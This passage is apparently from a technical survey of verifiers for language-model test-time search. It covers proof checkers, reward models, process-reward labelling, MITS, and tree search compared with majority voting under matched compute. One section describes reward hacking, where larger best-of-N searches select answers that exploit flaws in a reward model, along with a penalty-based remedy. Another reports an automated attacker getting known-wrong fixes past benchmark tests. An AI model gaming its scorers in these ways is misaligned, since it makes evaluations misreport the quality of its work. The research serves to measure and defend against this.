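| Code execution | A program and test inputs | Pass or fail, or the share of tests passed | People or a model write the tests |
| Outcome reward model | The task and a finished answer | One number | They train a model on answers with known outcomes |
| Process reward model | The task and the solution up to some step | One number per step | They train a model on labelled steps |
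| Agreement | Several finished answers to the same task | The share of samples that give each answer | They count, with no training |
| Self-evaluation | The task, a solution and a question about its quality | A yes or no, a mark or a probability | They write a prompt |

### Proof checkers and code execution

Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so an invalid proof fails however wildly a language model guesses. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, describes an audit of five benchmarks that found thousands of defects in formal statements, including some that were trivially true and others that no proof could establish. The risk grows when a model writes the formal statement. One system that translated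 answers into formal statements and then proved them had a precision of 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

Running code against tests catches only the errors those tests cover. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker that kept revising its attempts got a fix known to be wrong past the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Outside a benchmark, there may be no tests until a model writes some, and these tend to reject correct code. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the repair tests that models wrote were defective and rejected the correct fix.

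### Reward models for answers and for steps

No program can execute an ordinary written solution, so developers train a model to estimate whether it is right. To build an outcome reward model, they collect finished answers, mark each right or wrong against an answer key, and train the model to predict the mark. These labels are easy to produce, but they don't show where the mistake is in a wrong solution.

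A process reward model scores each step given the task and all the steps so far. Developers usually start from a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that produces a single number r between 0 and 1. If y is the step's label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the training loss is:

loss = −[y × ln r + (1 − y) × ln(1 − r)]

As in ordinary training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The search can use the step scores directly, but to choose among finished solutions it has to reduce each solution's step scores to one number. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared ways of doing this, drawing eight solutions per problem on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Picking the solution whose last step scored highest gave 72.7%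 accuracy, and the mean, minimum and product of the step scores all gave about 72%. The sum gave only 67.6%, probably because it favours long solutions.

### Step labels from rollouts

Having people label steps is slow and expensive, so researchers usually complete the solution many times from each step and measure how often it comes out right. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's Qwen team took about 500,000 questions with known answers, generated six to eight solutions to each, and split the solutions into steps at the blank lines. A model then wrote eight independent completions from the end of each step. The soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise, so three successes out of eight give a soft label of 0.375 and a hard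 label of 1. The team dropped all the steps after the first one labelled 0, since their correctness no longer matters.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, labelled about a million steps this way, which takes some eight million completions. Giving every step the label of the final answer takes less computation, but according to *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025), the resulting estimates are less accurate.

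A more basic problem with rollouts is that they measure whether the model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is right. Suppose a step contains an error that the model notices and repairs in 20% of completions. The chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83%, so the wrong step will probably get a hard label of 1. If a step is correct but the problem is so hard that only 5% of completions succeed, the chance that all eight fail is 0.95⁸ = 66%, so the step will probably get a 0. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the noise mainly to weak completing models. A stronger model would solve more of the hard problems, but it would also repair more of the errors. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven completing models with human labels and found that they agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps. Agreement was 63% for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters.

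Several groups have tried to make the labels more accurate. Xie and colleagues had a second model check each successful rollout for a later step that explicitly corrected the step being labeled. If there was one, the rollout counted as a failure for that step. This raised agreement with human labels by one to ten percentage points, depending on the models. *GenPRM* (2025) divides the success rate after a step by the success rate before it. If six of eight completions started before a step succeed, but only three of eight started after it do, the ratio is 0.5, so the step was harmful even though its hard label is 1. The Qwen team kept only the solutions in which the first error was at the same step according to both the rollouts and a language-model judge, about 40% of the data. A model trained on these solutions was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels.

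Training a process reward model on better labels doesn't necessarily lead to better answers. Zhang and colleagues trained these models on labels from different sources and tested each with best-of-8 and with ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one.

| Source of the step labels | Labelled samples | ProcessBench score (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
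|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| None (majority vote over the eight) | – | – | 66.2% |

The model trained on human labels was the best of the three at finding errors and the worst at selecting answers, and a plain majority vote selected answers better than any of them. This is partly because solutions often reach the right answer through faulty steps, and best-of-8 accuracy doesn't reward a model for detecting those steps. Xie and colleagues' tests show a similar pattern. After correcting the labels, they also had the model rescore its own training data and replaced labels that differed sharply from its scores. Together, these changes raised its ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 57.4 and its best-of-8 accuracy from 71.5% to 75.9%, while a majority vote reached 75.8%. So a trained process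 model is often no better than a majority vote at picking a finished answer, and its main advantage is that it can also score unfinished solutions.

### Agreement and self-evaluation

Agreement, the score used in majority voting, needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't work directly for essays or long proofs. It can also score an unfinished solution if the model completes it several times, though this again requires extra compute for rollouts.

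Self-evaluation needs only a prompt. The method in Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, is typical. The prompt asks whether the reasoning so far is correct, and the program converts the model's probability for its reply into a score. A "Yes" with probability 0.8 scores 0.8, and a "No" with probability 0.7 scores −0.7. To see how much the verifier matters, Xu and colleagues ran the same searches with a trained process reward model and with the small model Llama-3.1-8B judging its own work. These are average accuracies over three mathematics benchmarks and one of short programs:

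| Method | Trained process reward model | Llama-3.1-8B judging itself |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass (no verifier) | 39.62% | 39.62% |
| Best of 16 | 54.25% | 40.24% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 56.14% | 42.07% |
| Width-limited tree search | 62.40% | 45.12% |

The model gained almost nothing from 16 attempts when it judged them itself. Larger models judge better, but not always well. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted meaningless responses, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. A verifier can also catch fewer wrong answers as the model it checks gets stronger. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers the verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%. The same verifier also rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those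 to the easiest quarter.

### Mutual Information Tree Search

Mutual Information Tree Search (MITS) uses the model's own probabilities without asking for its opinion. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MITS*, start from the observation that a stock phrase such as "let's consider each part in turn" is plausible in almost any solution, whereas a useful step is plausible mainly because of the question. Their score for a chain of steps S and a question q is the pointwise mutual information:

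PMI(q; S) = ln [p(S | q) / p(S)]

Here p(S | q) is the probability that the model gives the chain when the question is in the prompt, and p(S) is the probability without the question. Because the logarithm turns products into sums, each new step adds its own term:

ln p(step | question, earlier steps) − ln p(step | earlier steps)

One example question is whether the ship that recovered Apollo 13 was named after a World War II battle. Suppose the step naming the ship, the USS Iwo Jima, has probability 0.02 with the question in the prompt and 0.00001 without it. That step adds ln(0.02/0.00001) = ln 2,000 ≈ 7.6. A stock phrase whose probability is 0.3 with the question and 0.2 without it adds ln 1.5 ≈ 0.4. Computing the term takes two evaluations of existing text, so the search needs no rollouts.

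Like *Tree of Thoughts*, the program uses beam search, keeping only the most promising partial solutions at each step, in this case the best 32. It samples three candidates for each next step by default and adjusts the number according to how uncertain the model is. Most steps raise a chain's score, which would favour long chains, so the program divides the total by the number of steps. At the end, it multiplies each chain's score by the share of the top chains that give the same answer. For example, suppose there are four top chains and three of them agree. A chain with a score of 2.0 that gives the other answer ends up with 0.5, and loses to a chain with a score of 1.5 that gives the shared answer, which ends up with 1.125.

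Li and colleagues tested MITS with the small model Qwen2.5-3B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. The vote used 32 samples, and RAP and rStar, the Monte Carlo tree searches from the previous section, used 32 rollouts each.

| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 47.34% | – |
| Majority vote | 56.12% | 2.75 |
| RAP | 60.56% | 203.42 |
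| rStar | 65.32% | 815.67 |
| MITS | 68.45% | 64.41 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, MITS scored 92.55% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, while rStar scored 87.24%. On CommonsenseQA with the same model, rStar scored slightly higher than MITS, 85.73% to 84.80%.

MITS clearly takes less compute than a search with rollouts, but it still took 23 times as long as the vote, and Li and colleagues did not test the vote with that much extra time. The final weighting by agreement also contributes a good deal to MITS's accuracy. On StrategyQA, accuracy was 63.34% when they returned the chain with the highest PMI, below rStar's, and rose to 68.86% when the top 16 chains voted. This is unsurprising, because PMI measures whether a step is specific to the question, not whether it is true, so a confident false statement about the right ship would also score well.

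### What share of the accepted answers is right

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, which is better than many of the verifiers above. If 10% of samples are right, then 1,000 samples contain 100 right answers and 900 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 90 of each, so half of the accepted answers are right. If only 1% of samples are right, it accepts 9 of the 10 right answers and 99 of the 990 wrong ones, so only about 8% of the accepted answers are right. Drawing ten times as many samples multiplies all of these counts by ten, so the percentages stay the same.

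Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the general formula for a system that returns one of its accepted answers at random. Let a be the chance that a sample is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. With N samples:

P(returned answer is right) = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it doesn't depend on N. With the verifier above, the formula gives these results:

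| Samples | 10% right: at least one right | 10% right: returned answer right | 1% right: at least one right | 1% right: returned answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% | 63% | 8.3% |

Sampling therefore helps least on hard tasks, where it seems most needed. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern when human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted. The share of wrong answers rose with the number of samples a problem had needed.

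When only 1% of candidate answers are right, accepting wrong answers is a bigger problem than rejecting right ones. Accepting every right answer instead of 90% of them raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 8% to only 9%. Cutting the acceptance of wrong answers from 10% to 1% raises it to 48%.

If three judges with these error rates erred independently, a majority vote would accept 97.2% of right answers and 2.8% of wrong ones, raising the share of accepted answers that are right from 8% to 26%. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that for a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted the answer. A majority vote is more likely to accept such an answer than a single judge would be. Voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are right whenever it increases the acceptance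 rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. This happened with real judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### How accurate the verifier has to be

Tree search calls the verifier far more often than best-of-N does, so it should need a more accurate one. The classic study of this is *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024), now mainly of historical interest because its models, such as CodeLlama and GPT-3.5, are out of date. The tasks were to write database queries and to solve GSM8K problems with short programs. Chen and colleagues built an artificial verifier with access to the right answer, which returned the true score with a set probability and the opposite score otherwise. When that probability was 80% or less, tree search did worse than best-of-N. At 90%, it improved sharply and began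 to beat best-of-N. With a perfect verifier, it solved 76.2% of the problems on Spider, one of the query benchmarks, against 71.0% for best-of-N.

Real verifiers fell short of this. Given one right and one wrong query from Spider, GPT-4 Turbo scored the right one higher 76.5% of the time. When Chen and colleagues rejected queries that failed to run and showed GPT-3.5 the results of the others, its accuracy on such pairs rose from 67.0% to 90.0%. Even then, tree search solved 66.0% of the Spider problems, compared with 67.0% for best-of-N, and took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

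Later tests with better verifiers have given mixed results. Cinquin and colleagues used a process reward model trained for mathematics. Best-of-8 reached 72.7%, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%, so no tree search beat best-of-8, although a perfect selector would have reached 79.8%. They attribute this to unreliable early scores. Near the end of a solution, a step's score had a correlation of about 0.5 with whether the answer was right, but ten steps earlier the correlation was about 0.37. Most tree searches depend on these early scores, which best-of-N can ignore. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that process reward models guide a search better than outcome models do, which may well be true, but they may still not guide it well enough. However, Cinquin and colleagues tested only one model with one verifier.

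In Xu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary Monte Carlo tree search beat best-of-16 by less than two points with either verifier. Their own width-limited search, which caps the number of partial solutions it keeps at each depth, beat best-of-16 by 8.2 points with the trained verifier and by 4.9 points when the model judged itself. This suggests that a well-designed search can benefit from quite imperfect scores. Neither study varied the verifier's accuracy in controlled steps, so the 90% threshold has been shown only for the models of 2024.

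### How search exploits a flawed score

The calculation with the imperfect verifier assumed that the system picks at random among accepted answers. Most systems pick the answer with the highest score, which can be worse. Suppose one sample in 200 contains an error that makes the verifier score it above all other answers. Best-of-N will return such a sample whenever one appears, which happens about 4% of the time with 8 samples and about 92% of the time with 512. A larger search is therefore more likely to find rare flaws in the verifier as well as rare right answers. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

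*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured how the accuracy of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, changed as N, the number of responses sampled per question, rose from 1 to 512. With OASST, a general-purpose reward model, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. Two newer reward models of similar size showed the same rise and fall. One question asked for the difference in weight between two people's laundry, and the right answer was 100 pounds. Of 1,000 responses, the highest-scoring was long and carefully numbered, but it made an error halfway through and concluded 50 pounds. A short, correct response to another question ranked 976th.

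Drawing more samples does no harm if the verifier overrates every answer by the same amount, because its ranking is still perfect, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. The harm comes from errors that favour particular kinds of wrong answer. For best-of-N, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction once. If quality rises and then falls, the simplest remedy is to stop at the peak, but finding it requires tasks with known answers.

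Yu and colleagues' remedy is to distrust high scores on unusual answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. On an unfamiliar kind of response, the network's predictions are poor, and the size of the error serves as a penalty:

adjusted score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

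| How the system picks an answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, the only benchmark that supplied its training data. On the other two, it worked best without the reward model, which means simply choosing the most typical answer. Some of the gain may also come from formatting, because the penalty favours responses that end in the required format, and the winning laundry response did not.

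One earlier method prevents the decline by keeping the selected answers statistically close to the model's ordinary output, but according to Yu and colleagues it rarely beats plain best-of-N with a well-chosen N. For tree search, *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) attributes much of the instability in verifier scores to noisy rollout labels. Reducing that noise during training and combining the scores of several verifiers during the search works better than either measure alone. Combining verifiers can only cancel errors that they don't share, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading language-model judges are worth about two independent votes.

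## Tree search against simpler uses of the same compute

In their survey, Wei and colleagues report that methods based on Monte Carlo tree search routinely gain 10% to 40% over greedy decoding, a single pass that always takes the most probable token, on tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics and programming. They don't say whether the gains are percentage points or relative improvements. The larger problem is that the figure compares dozens of attempts and a verifier with one attempt, since the survey's guide puts a typical mathematics search at 16 to 128 rollouts. The gains are good evidence that the extra compute raises accuracy, but they don't show that the tree does, because independent samples would also have raised it.

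In *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, Llama-3.1-8B solved 22.4% of the hardest problems in MATH-500 with greedy decoding. With 10,000 tokens per problem, it solved 33.3% using Monte Carlo tree search and 39.3% by generating separate full solutions and choosing among them with the verifier used in the tree search.

### Counting the full cost of a search

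A fair test gives every method the same compute and counts all of it, including abandoned branches, criticisms and verifier calls. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) does this with majority voting as the baseline. The model writes 16 independent chains of thought for each question. The program then draws N of them at random, 200 times for each of several values of N, and records how often the majority vote is right and how many tokens the N chains contain. The result is a curve of accuracy against tokens used. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it is more accurate than majority voting with the same number of tokens.

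Mirzaei tested seven methods this way, none of them a tree search, on models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting, and ten were reliably worse. With the largest model, two methods that repeatedly rewrite an answer fell 3.6 to 10.1 points below the curve. This casts some doubt on the gains of MCTSr, which also uses its rollouts for rewriting. An earlier budget-matched study that Mirzaei describes did include *Tree of Thoughts*, and voting usually did better there too. But that study used only 100 questions per dataset, so its margin of error is roughly three to eight points either way.

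Counting generated tokens still leaves out the verifier. Wei and colleagues propose a formula that includes it:

operations ≈ 2 × P_model × T_model + 2 × P_verifier × T_verifier + cost of running any checks

P is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens processed. The factor of 2 is there because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token.

Suppose a search runs 32 rollouts on a problem whose solutions have ten steps of 60 tokens each. The average rollout starts from a partial solution of three steps. The model writes four candidates for the fourth step (240 tokens) and continues one of them to the end (360 tokens). The total is 600 tokens, the same as a full sample, because the three extra candidates add as many tokens as the search saved by reusing three steps. The 32 rollouts therefore generate 19,200 tokens, the same as 32 full samples.

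If the verifier reads each new step once, it also processes 600 tokens per rollout. Best-of-N uses the same verifier compute per sample, but a majority vote needs no verifier and can use all its compute to generate samples. The table gives the number of samples each method could generate with the compute of the 32-rollout search.

| Verifier | Best-of-N | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Same size as the model, reads each step once | 32 | 64 |
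| Same size, rereads the whole solution every time | 57 | 115 |
| 7 billion parameters, with a model of 1.5 billion, reads each step once | 32 | 181 |

In practice, each rollout of a tree search can use much more compute than a single sample. In experiments by Cinquin and colleagues, where no tree search beat best-of-8, Monte Carlo tree search generated 10.9 times as many tokens as best-of-8, enough for 87 samples. Less than 1% of the tokens from the search ended up in the answers it returned.

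### Results with matched budgets

*Aligning Tree-Search Policies* compared five uses of the same output budget on three open models. All of them used the same process reward model, and the budgets were 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens per problem. The extended chain in the table is one solution that the model keeps resuming after a prompt to think about the problem again. These are accuracies averaged over the three budgets:

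| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, hard MATH problems | Qwen2.5-7B, hard MATH problems | Qwen3-32B, hard MATH problems | Qwen2.5-7B, physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.4% | 49.3% | 73.1% | 10.6% |
| One extended chain | 24.5% | 49.3% | 74.4% | 11.7% |
| Repeated sampling | 42.7% | 66.6% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 39.0% | 64.5% | 75.8% | 23.7% |
| BG-MCTS | 43.4% | 69.1% | 79.8% | 24.6% |

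On mathematics, ordinary tree search did slightly worse than repeated sampling with every model. BG-MCTS, the budget-aware version, did better than repeated sampling by 0.7 to 3.3 points. It scales the exploration term by ρ, the share of the budget that remains, and adds a bonus to each unfinished node:

bonus = (1 − ρ) × depth of the node / usual depth of a finished answer

If answers usually finish at depth 10, a node at depth 6 gets a bonus of 0.06 when 90% of the budget remains and 0.54 when 10% remains. The individual results are noisy. With Llama and 30,000 tokens, a version without the bonus scored 48.5%, while the full method scored 44.3%. The budget also doesn't count the verifier's computation, which probably favours the tree searches because they score many partial solutions.

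The large advantage on physics has a different explanation. The researchers had no trained verifier for partial physics solutions, so they completed each one five times and scored it by the share of completions that matched the official answer. The official answers therefore guided the tree search, whereas repeated sampling took a majority vote. In the published algorithm, the five completions also didn't count towards the budget. The result is a useful estimate of what tree search could do with a very accurate verifier, but a real user wouldn't have one that relies on the official answers.

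In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) included the verifier when they counted compute. They paired a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with verifiers built on a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, and averaged the results over five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and logic. Their method, VGSC, generates five reasoning chains separately. At each step it samples a candidate and accepts it with a probability that depends on one score for whether the step is correct and another for whether the solution is likely to succeed from there. After five rejections in a row, it picks one of the rejected candidates at random, favouring those with better scores. It then takes a vote over the five chains' answers.

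| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 47.9% | 587 | 2.1 |
| Majority vote over 25 | 56.2% | 14,778 | 44.6 |
| Vote over 25, weighted by verifier score | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253.1 |
| Beam search on step correctness | 46.0% | 19,837 | 338.9 |
| Beam search on likely success | 58.7% | 12,337 | 211.4 |
| The same beam search with a vote over its answers | 60.7% | 12,639 | 216.5 |
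| VGSC, best setting | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290.2 |

The plain and weighted votes over 25 samples generate almost the same number of tokens, but the weighted vote takes 5.7 times as many operations because its verifier is much larger than the model. A plain vote could use about 140 samples for the same compute, but Fadeeva and colleagues didn't test this. Going from 5 samples to 25 raised the plain vote's score by 3.2 points, so another fivefold increase might bring it close to the weighted vote, if the gains hadn't levelled off by then. VGSC would probably still be ahead. Beam search on step correctness did worse than a single sample despite using about 160 times the compute.

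These tests suggest that tree search clearly beats simpler methods when its verifier is nearly perfect, as in the physics test or with the artificial verifier that Chen and colleagues built. With a trained verifier on familiar mathematics, tree search with a carefully designed search policy is better by a few points. Ordinary tree search usually does no better than repeated sampling, and voting or best-of-N is much easier to run. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters that were not using long chains of thought, so it may not carry over to the strongest current models.

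### Noisy step scores

The best-supported explanation for the failures of tree search is that step scores are unreliable. Fadeeva and colleagues built their verifier from a model trained for mathematics. Beam search guided by step-correctness scores beat a single sample on MATH (77.4% to 70.6%) but lost on science questions (44.8% to 56.0%), common sense and logic. On subsets of 100 problems, widening the beam also lowered accuracy on the science questions and on harder olympiad mathematics, while beam search remained competitive on MATH. Cinquin and colleagues likewise found that their process reward model's scores tracked correctness better on the two benchmarks it was trained on than on others.

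Some of this error is systematic. A step verifier will give a high score to steps that restate the problem or list the constraints, because they are correct, even though they bring the solution no closer. A beam that keeps the highest-scoring steps can fill up with them. Scoring steps by their estimated chance of success instead of their correctness raised the average accuracy of beam search from 46.0% to 58.7%.

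Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, give a mathematical account of the random part. Suppose that one of n candidate steps is right, that its true quality is higher than the others' by Δ, and that the verifier adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every score. The more wrong candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them gets a lucky score. The luckiest gains about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), which is 2.33σ when n = 16. The right candidate stays ahead of it, on average, only while n is below

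n_max = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

The limit is between two and three candidates if Δ = σ, 16 if Δ = 2.33σ, and 91 if Δ = 3σ, so a modest improvement in the verifier allows a much wider search.

The formula shows where selection becomes more likely to pick a wrong candidate than the right one. Under the same assumptions, selection is still more accurate than a single sample beyond that point, as long as Δ is above zero. If one candidate in 16 is right, a random draw finds it one time in 16, and picking the highest score finds it more often. Selection does worse than a single sample only if the verifier gives higher scores to particular kinds of wrong step, as the flawed reward models did in the best-of-N experiments.

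Dalal and colleagues' experiments suggest that this does happen. They ran beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects with three models of about 7 billion parameters each. Scoring candidates by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text, lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9 at a beam width of four, and left Qwen's unchanged. The same search with a process reward model gained 3.4 to 8.9 points over a single sample. Both searches generate the same number of candidates, so the comparison between the two scores is fair. The comparison with a single sample doesn't hold compute equal, because a beam of width four generates 16 candidates for every step.

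Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, found a similar effect in much larger models. They tested eight models, six of them reasoning models, on AIME and on graduate-level science questions, using a beam search that keeps the most probable partial texts. Widening the beam left accuracy flat or reduced it, and accuracy fell sharply for DeepSeek's R1 beyond a width of two. Because the beam search had no trained verifier, the result shows that a model's own probabilities are a poor guide for the search, but it doesn't show that every tree search fails with reasoning models.

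### Low diversity among branches

The branches of a search tree share their early steps, so they tend to be right or wrong together more often than independent samples do. In *Aligning Tree-Search Policies*, Llama was tested on 60 AIME problems with 30,000 tokens each. Repeated sampling produced about 1,040 finished answers, of which 48 were right, while the tree search BG-MCTS produced about 900, of which 414 were right. Accuracy rose only from 5.6% to 10.6%, or about three more problems, so most of the extra right answers must have been repeats on problems already solved.

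In a more direct test, Fadeeva and colleagues gave beam search the same combined score that VGSC uses and let its finished answers vote. Beam search reached 60.8%, compared with 61.9% to 63.1% for VGSC at its two middle settings. The main remaining difference is that VGSC's five chains can't displace one another, so keeping them separate seems to add one to two points, a smaller effect than the choice of score has.

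Sampling the same idea twice also wastes tokens. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* notes that search trees inevitably contain steps with the same meaning in different words, and merges them. The width-limited search by Xu and colleagues, which beat best-of-16 by several points, instead removes heavily explored partial solutions after each finished solution, so that the next attempt has to follow a different plan.

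Merging can discard too much of the search tree, though. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested SSDP, which merges two neighbouring steps when their measured similarity exceeds 0.75 and permanently discards the unexplored lines below one of them. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, the search ran out of steps to extend on 1,308 of 1,319 problems. It scored about 24%, and raising the budget from 3,000 to 10,000 tokens barely helped because the search used only a small part of even the smallest budget. Mahila and colleagues suggest that small models represent different ideas too similarly for a fixed threshold to work. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, SSDP scored 56.56%, still well below the single-pass score of the slightly older Llama 3 8B in the MCTSr experiments, although those used a different set-up.

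### Budgets spread too thinly

Tree search can also spend many of its tokens on partial solutions. With four candidates per step and ten steps of 60 tokens, a search that goes straight down one path uses 2,400 tokens to reach its first answer. Repeated sampling would produce four answers with the same number of tokens. If the search also moves between branches, it uses even more tokens before reaching its first answer.

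Mahila and colleagues measured this with DPTS, a method based on Monte Carlo tree search, with four branches per node and a maximum depth of 16. They ran it on the 500 MATH problems and on GSM8K with two Llama models and budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. This table gives the share of MATH problems on which each search produced any finished answer, right or wrong, with the 8-billion-parameter model:

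| Method | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPTS | 26.0% | 46.6% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| SSDP | 67.4% | 76.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |

With the smaller model, DPTS's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.5% over the same range, so most of the improvement probably came from finishing more answers. On GSM8K, where solutions are shorter, DPTS with the larger model and 10,000 tokens finished an answer on 99.2% of problems. Mahila and colleagues did not include repeated sampling, so their study shows how tree searches perform at different budgets but not whether they beat that simpler method.

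*Aligning Tree-Search Policies* reports an extreme case with AB-MCTS, which normally treats each complete answer as a node. When it had to work step by step instead, it produced an average of less than one finished answer across all 60 AIME problems, with 10,000 tokens per problem. On the hard MATH problems, it scored 12.4%, about half the score of greedy decoding. With complete answers as nodes, it scored 31.1%.

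Small compute budgets therefore explain well why small searches fail, but not why large ones do. Cinquin and colleagues' search finished at least one answer on 97.8% of problems but still did worse than best-of-8. ReSCALE addresses the opposite problem, in which a large search concentrates on too few branches.

### Spending more on harder problems

The idea that test-time compute should depend on the problem goes back to Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They found that the best method varied greatly with difficulty, and that choosing how to allocate compute for each prompt could be more than four times as efficient as best-of-N. On problems that a small model already solved some of the time, extra test-time compute could also let it beat a model 14 times larger that used the same number of operations.

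Later work supports the first claim in a milder form. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that samples two answers, scores them with a trained verifier, and samples more only if the verifier rates both as wrong. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, it reached 77% accuracy with three quarters of the tokens that majority voting used. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) reports cutting beam search's token use on GSM8K from 3,120 to 2,580 with about the same accuracy. These savings are useful but well short of fourfold. Agarwal and colleagues add that whether longer reasoning helps on hard problems depends on the model. Qwen3-32B's long chains were right 45% of the time and its short ones 22%, while R1's short chains were right 61% of the time and its long ones 48%.

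The second claim has held up less well for the models in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies*. Repeated sampling with 30,000 tokens raised Qwen2.5-7B from 49.3% to 70.2% on the hard MATH problems, and BG-MCTS raised it to 71.1%. Qwen3-32B scored 73.1% with one greedy answer. Even without the verifier, 30,000 tokens from the smaller model take as many operations as about 6,600 from the larger one, far more than an ordinary solution to such a problem uses. The larger model was also newer, so the two differ in more than size. On AIME, both methods raised the smaller model from 10% in a single pass to 18.3%, while the larger model scored 26.7% in a single pass.

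## Reasoning models that search within one chain of thought

Most of the tree-search experiments so far used models that write a short solution and stop. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, often trying an approach, checking it and going back to try another. It explores alternatives, as a tree search does, but no program outside the text scores or selects them, so this still counts as single-pass generation. When the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, researchers disagreed about whether the models also used a hidden tree search.

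### Backtracking as text

A tree search program stores the branches and uses a formula to choose which one to extend, whereas a model reasoning in a long chain of thought writes its branches one after another in a single text. On the Game of 24 puzzle with 2, 5, 8 and 11, the model might start with 5 + 8 = 13, try the combinations of 2, 11 and 13, note that none of them makes 24, and start again from 11 − 5 = 6. The software only appends tokens, so the failed attempt stays in the text.

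*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its open reasoning model, describes how this behaviour develops in training. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any human solutions. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and fixed rules rewarded a right answer and the required format. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compared each response with the rest of its group:

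advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

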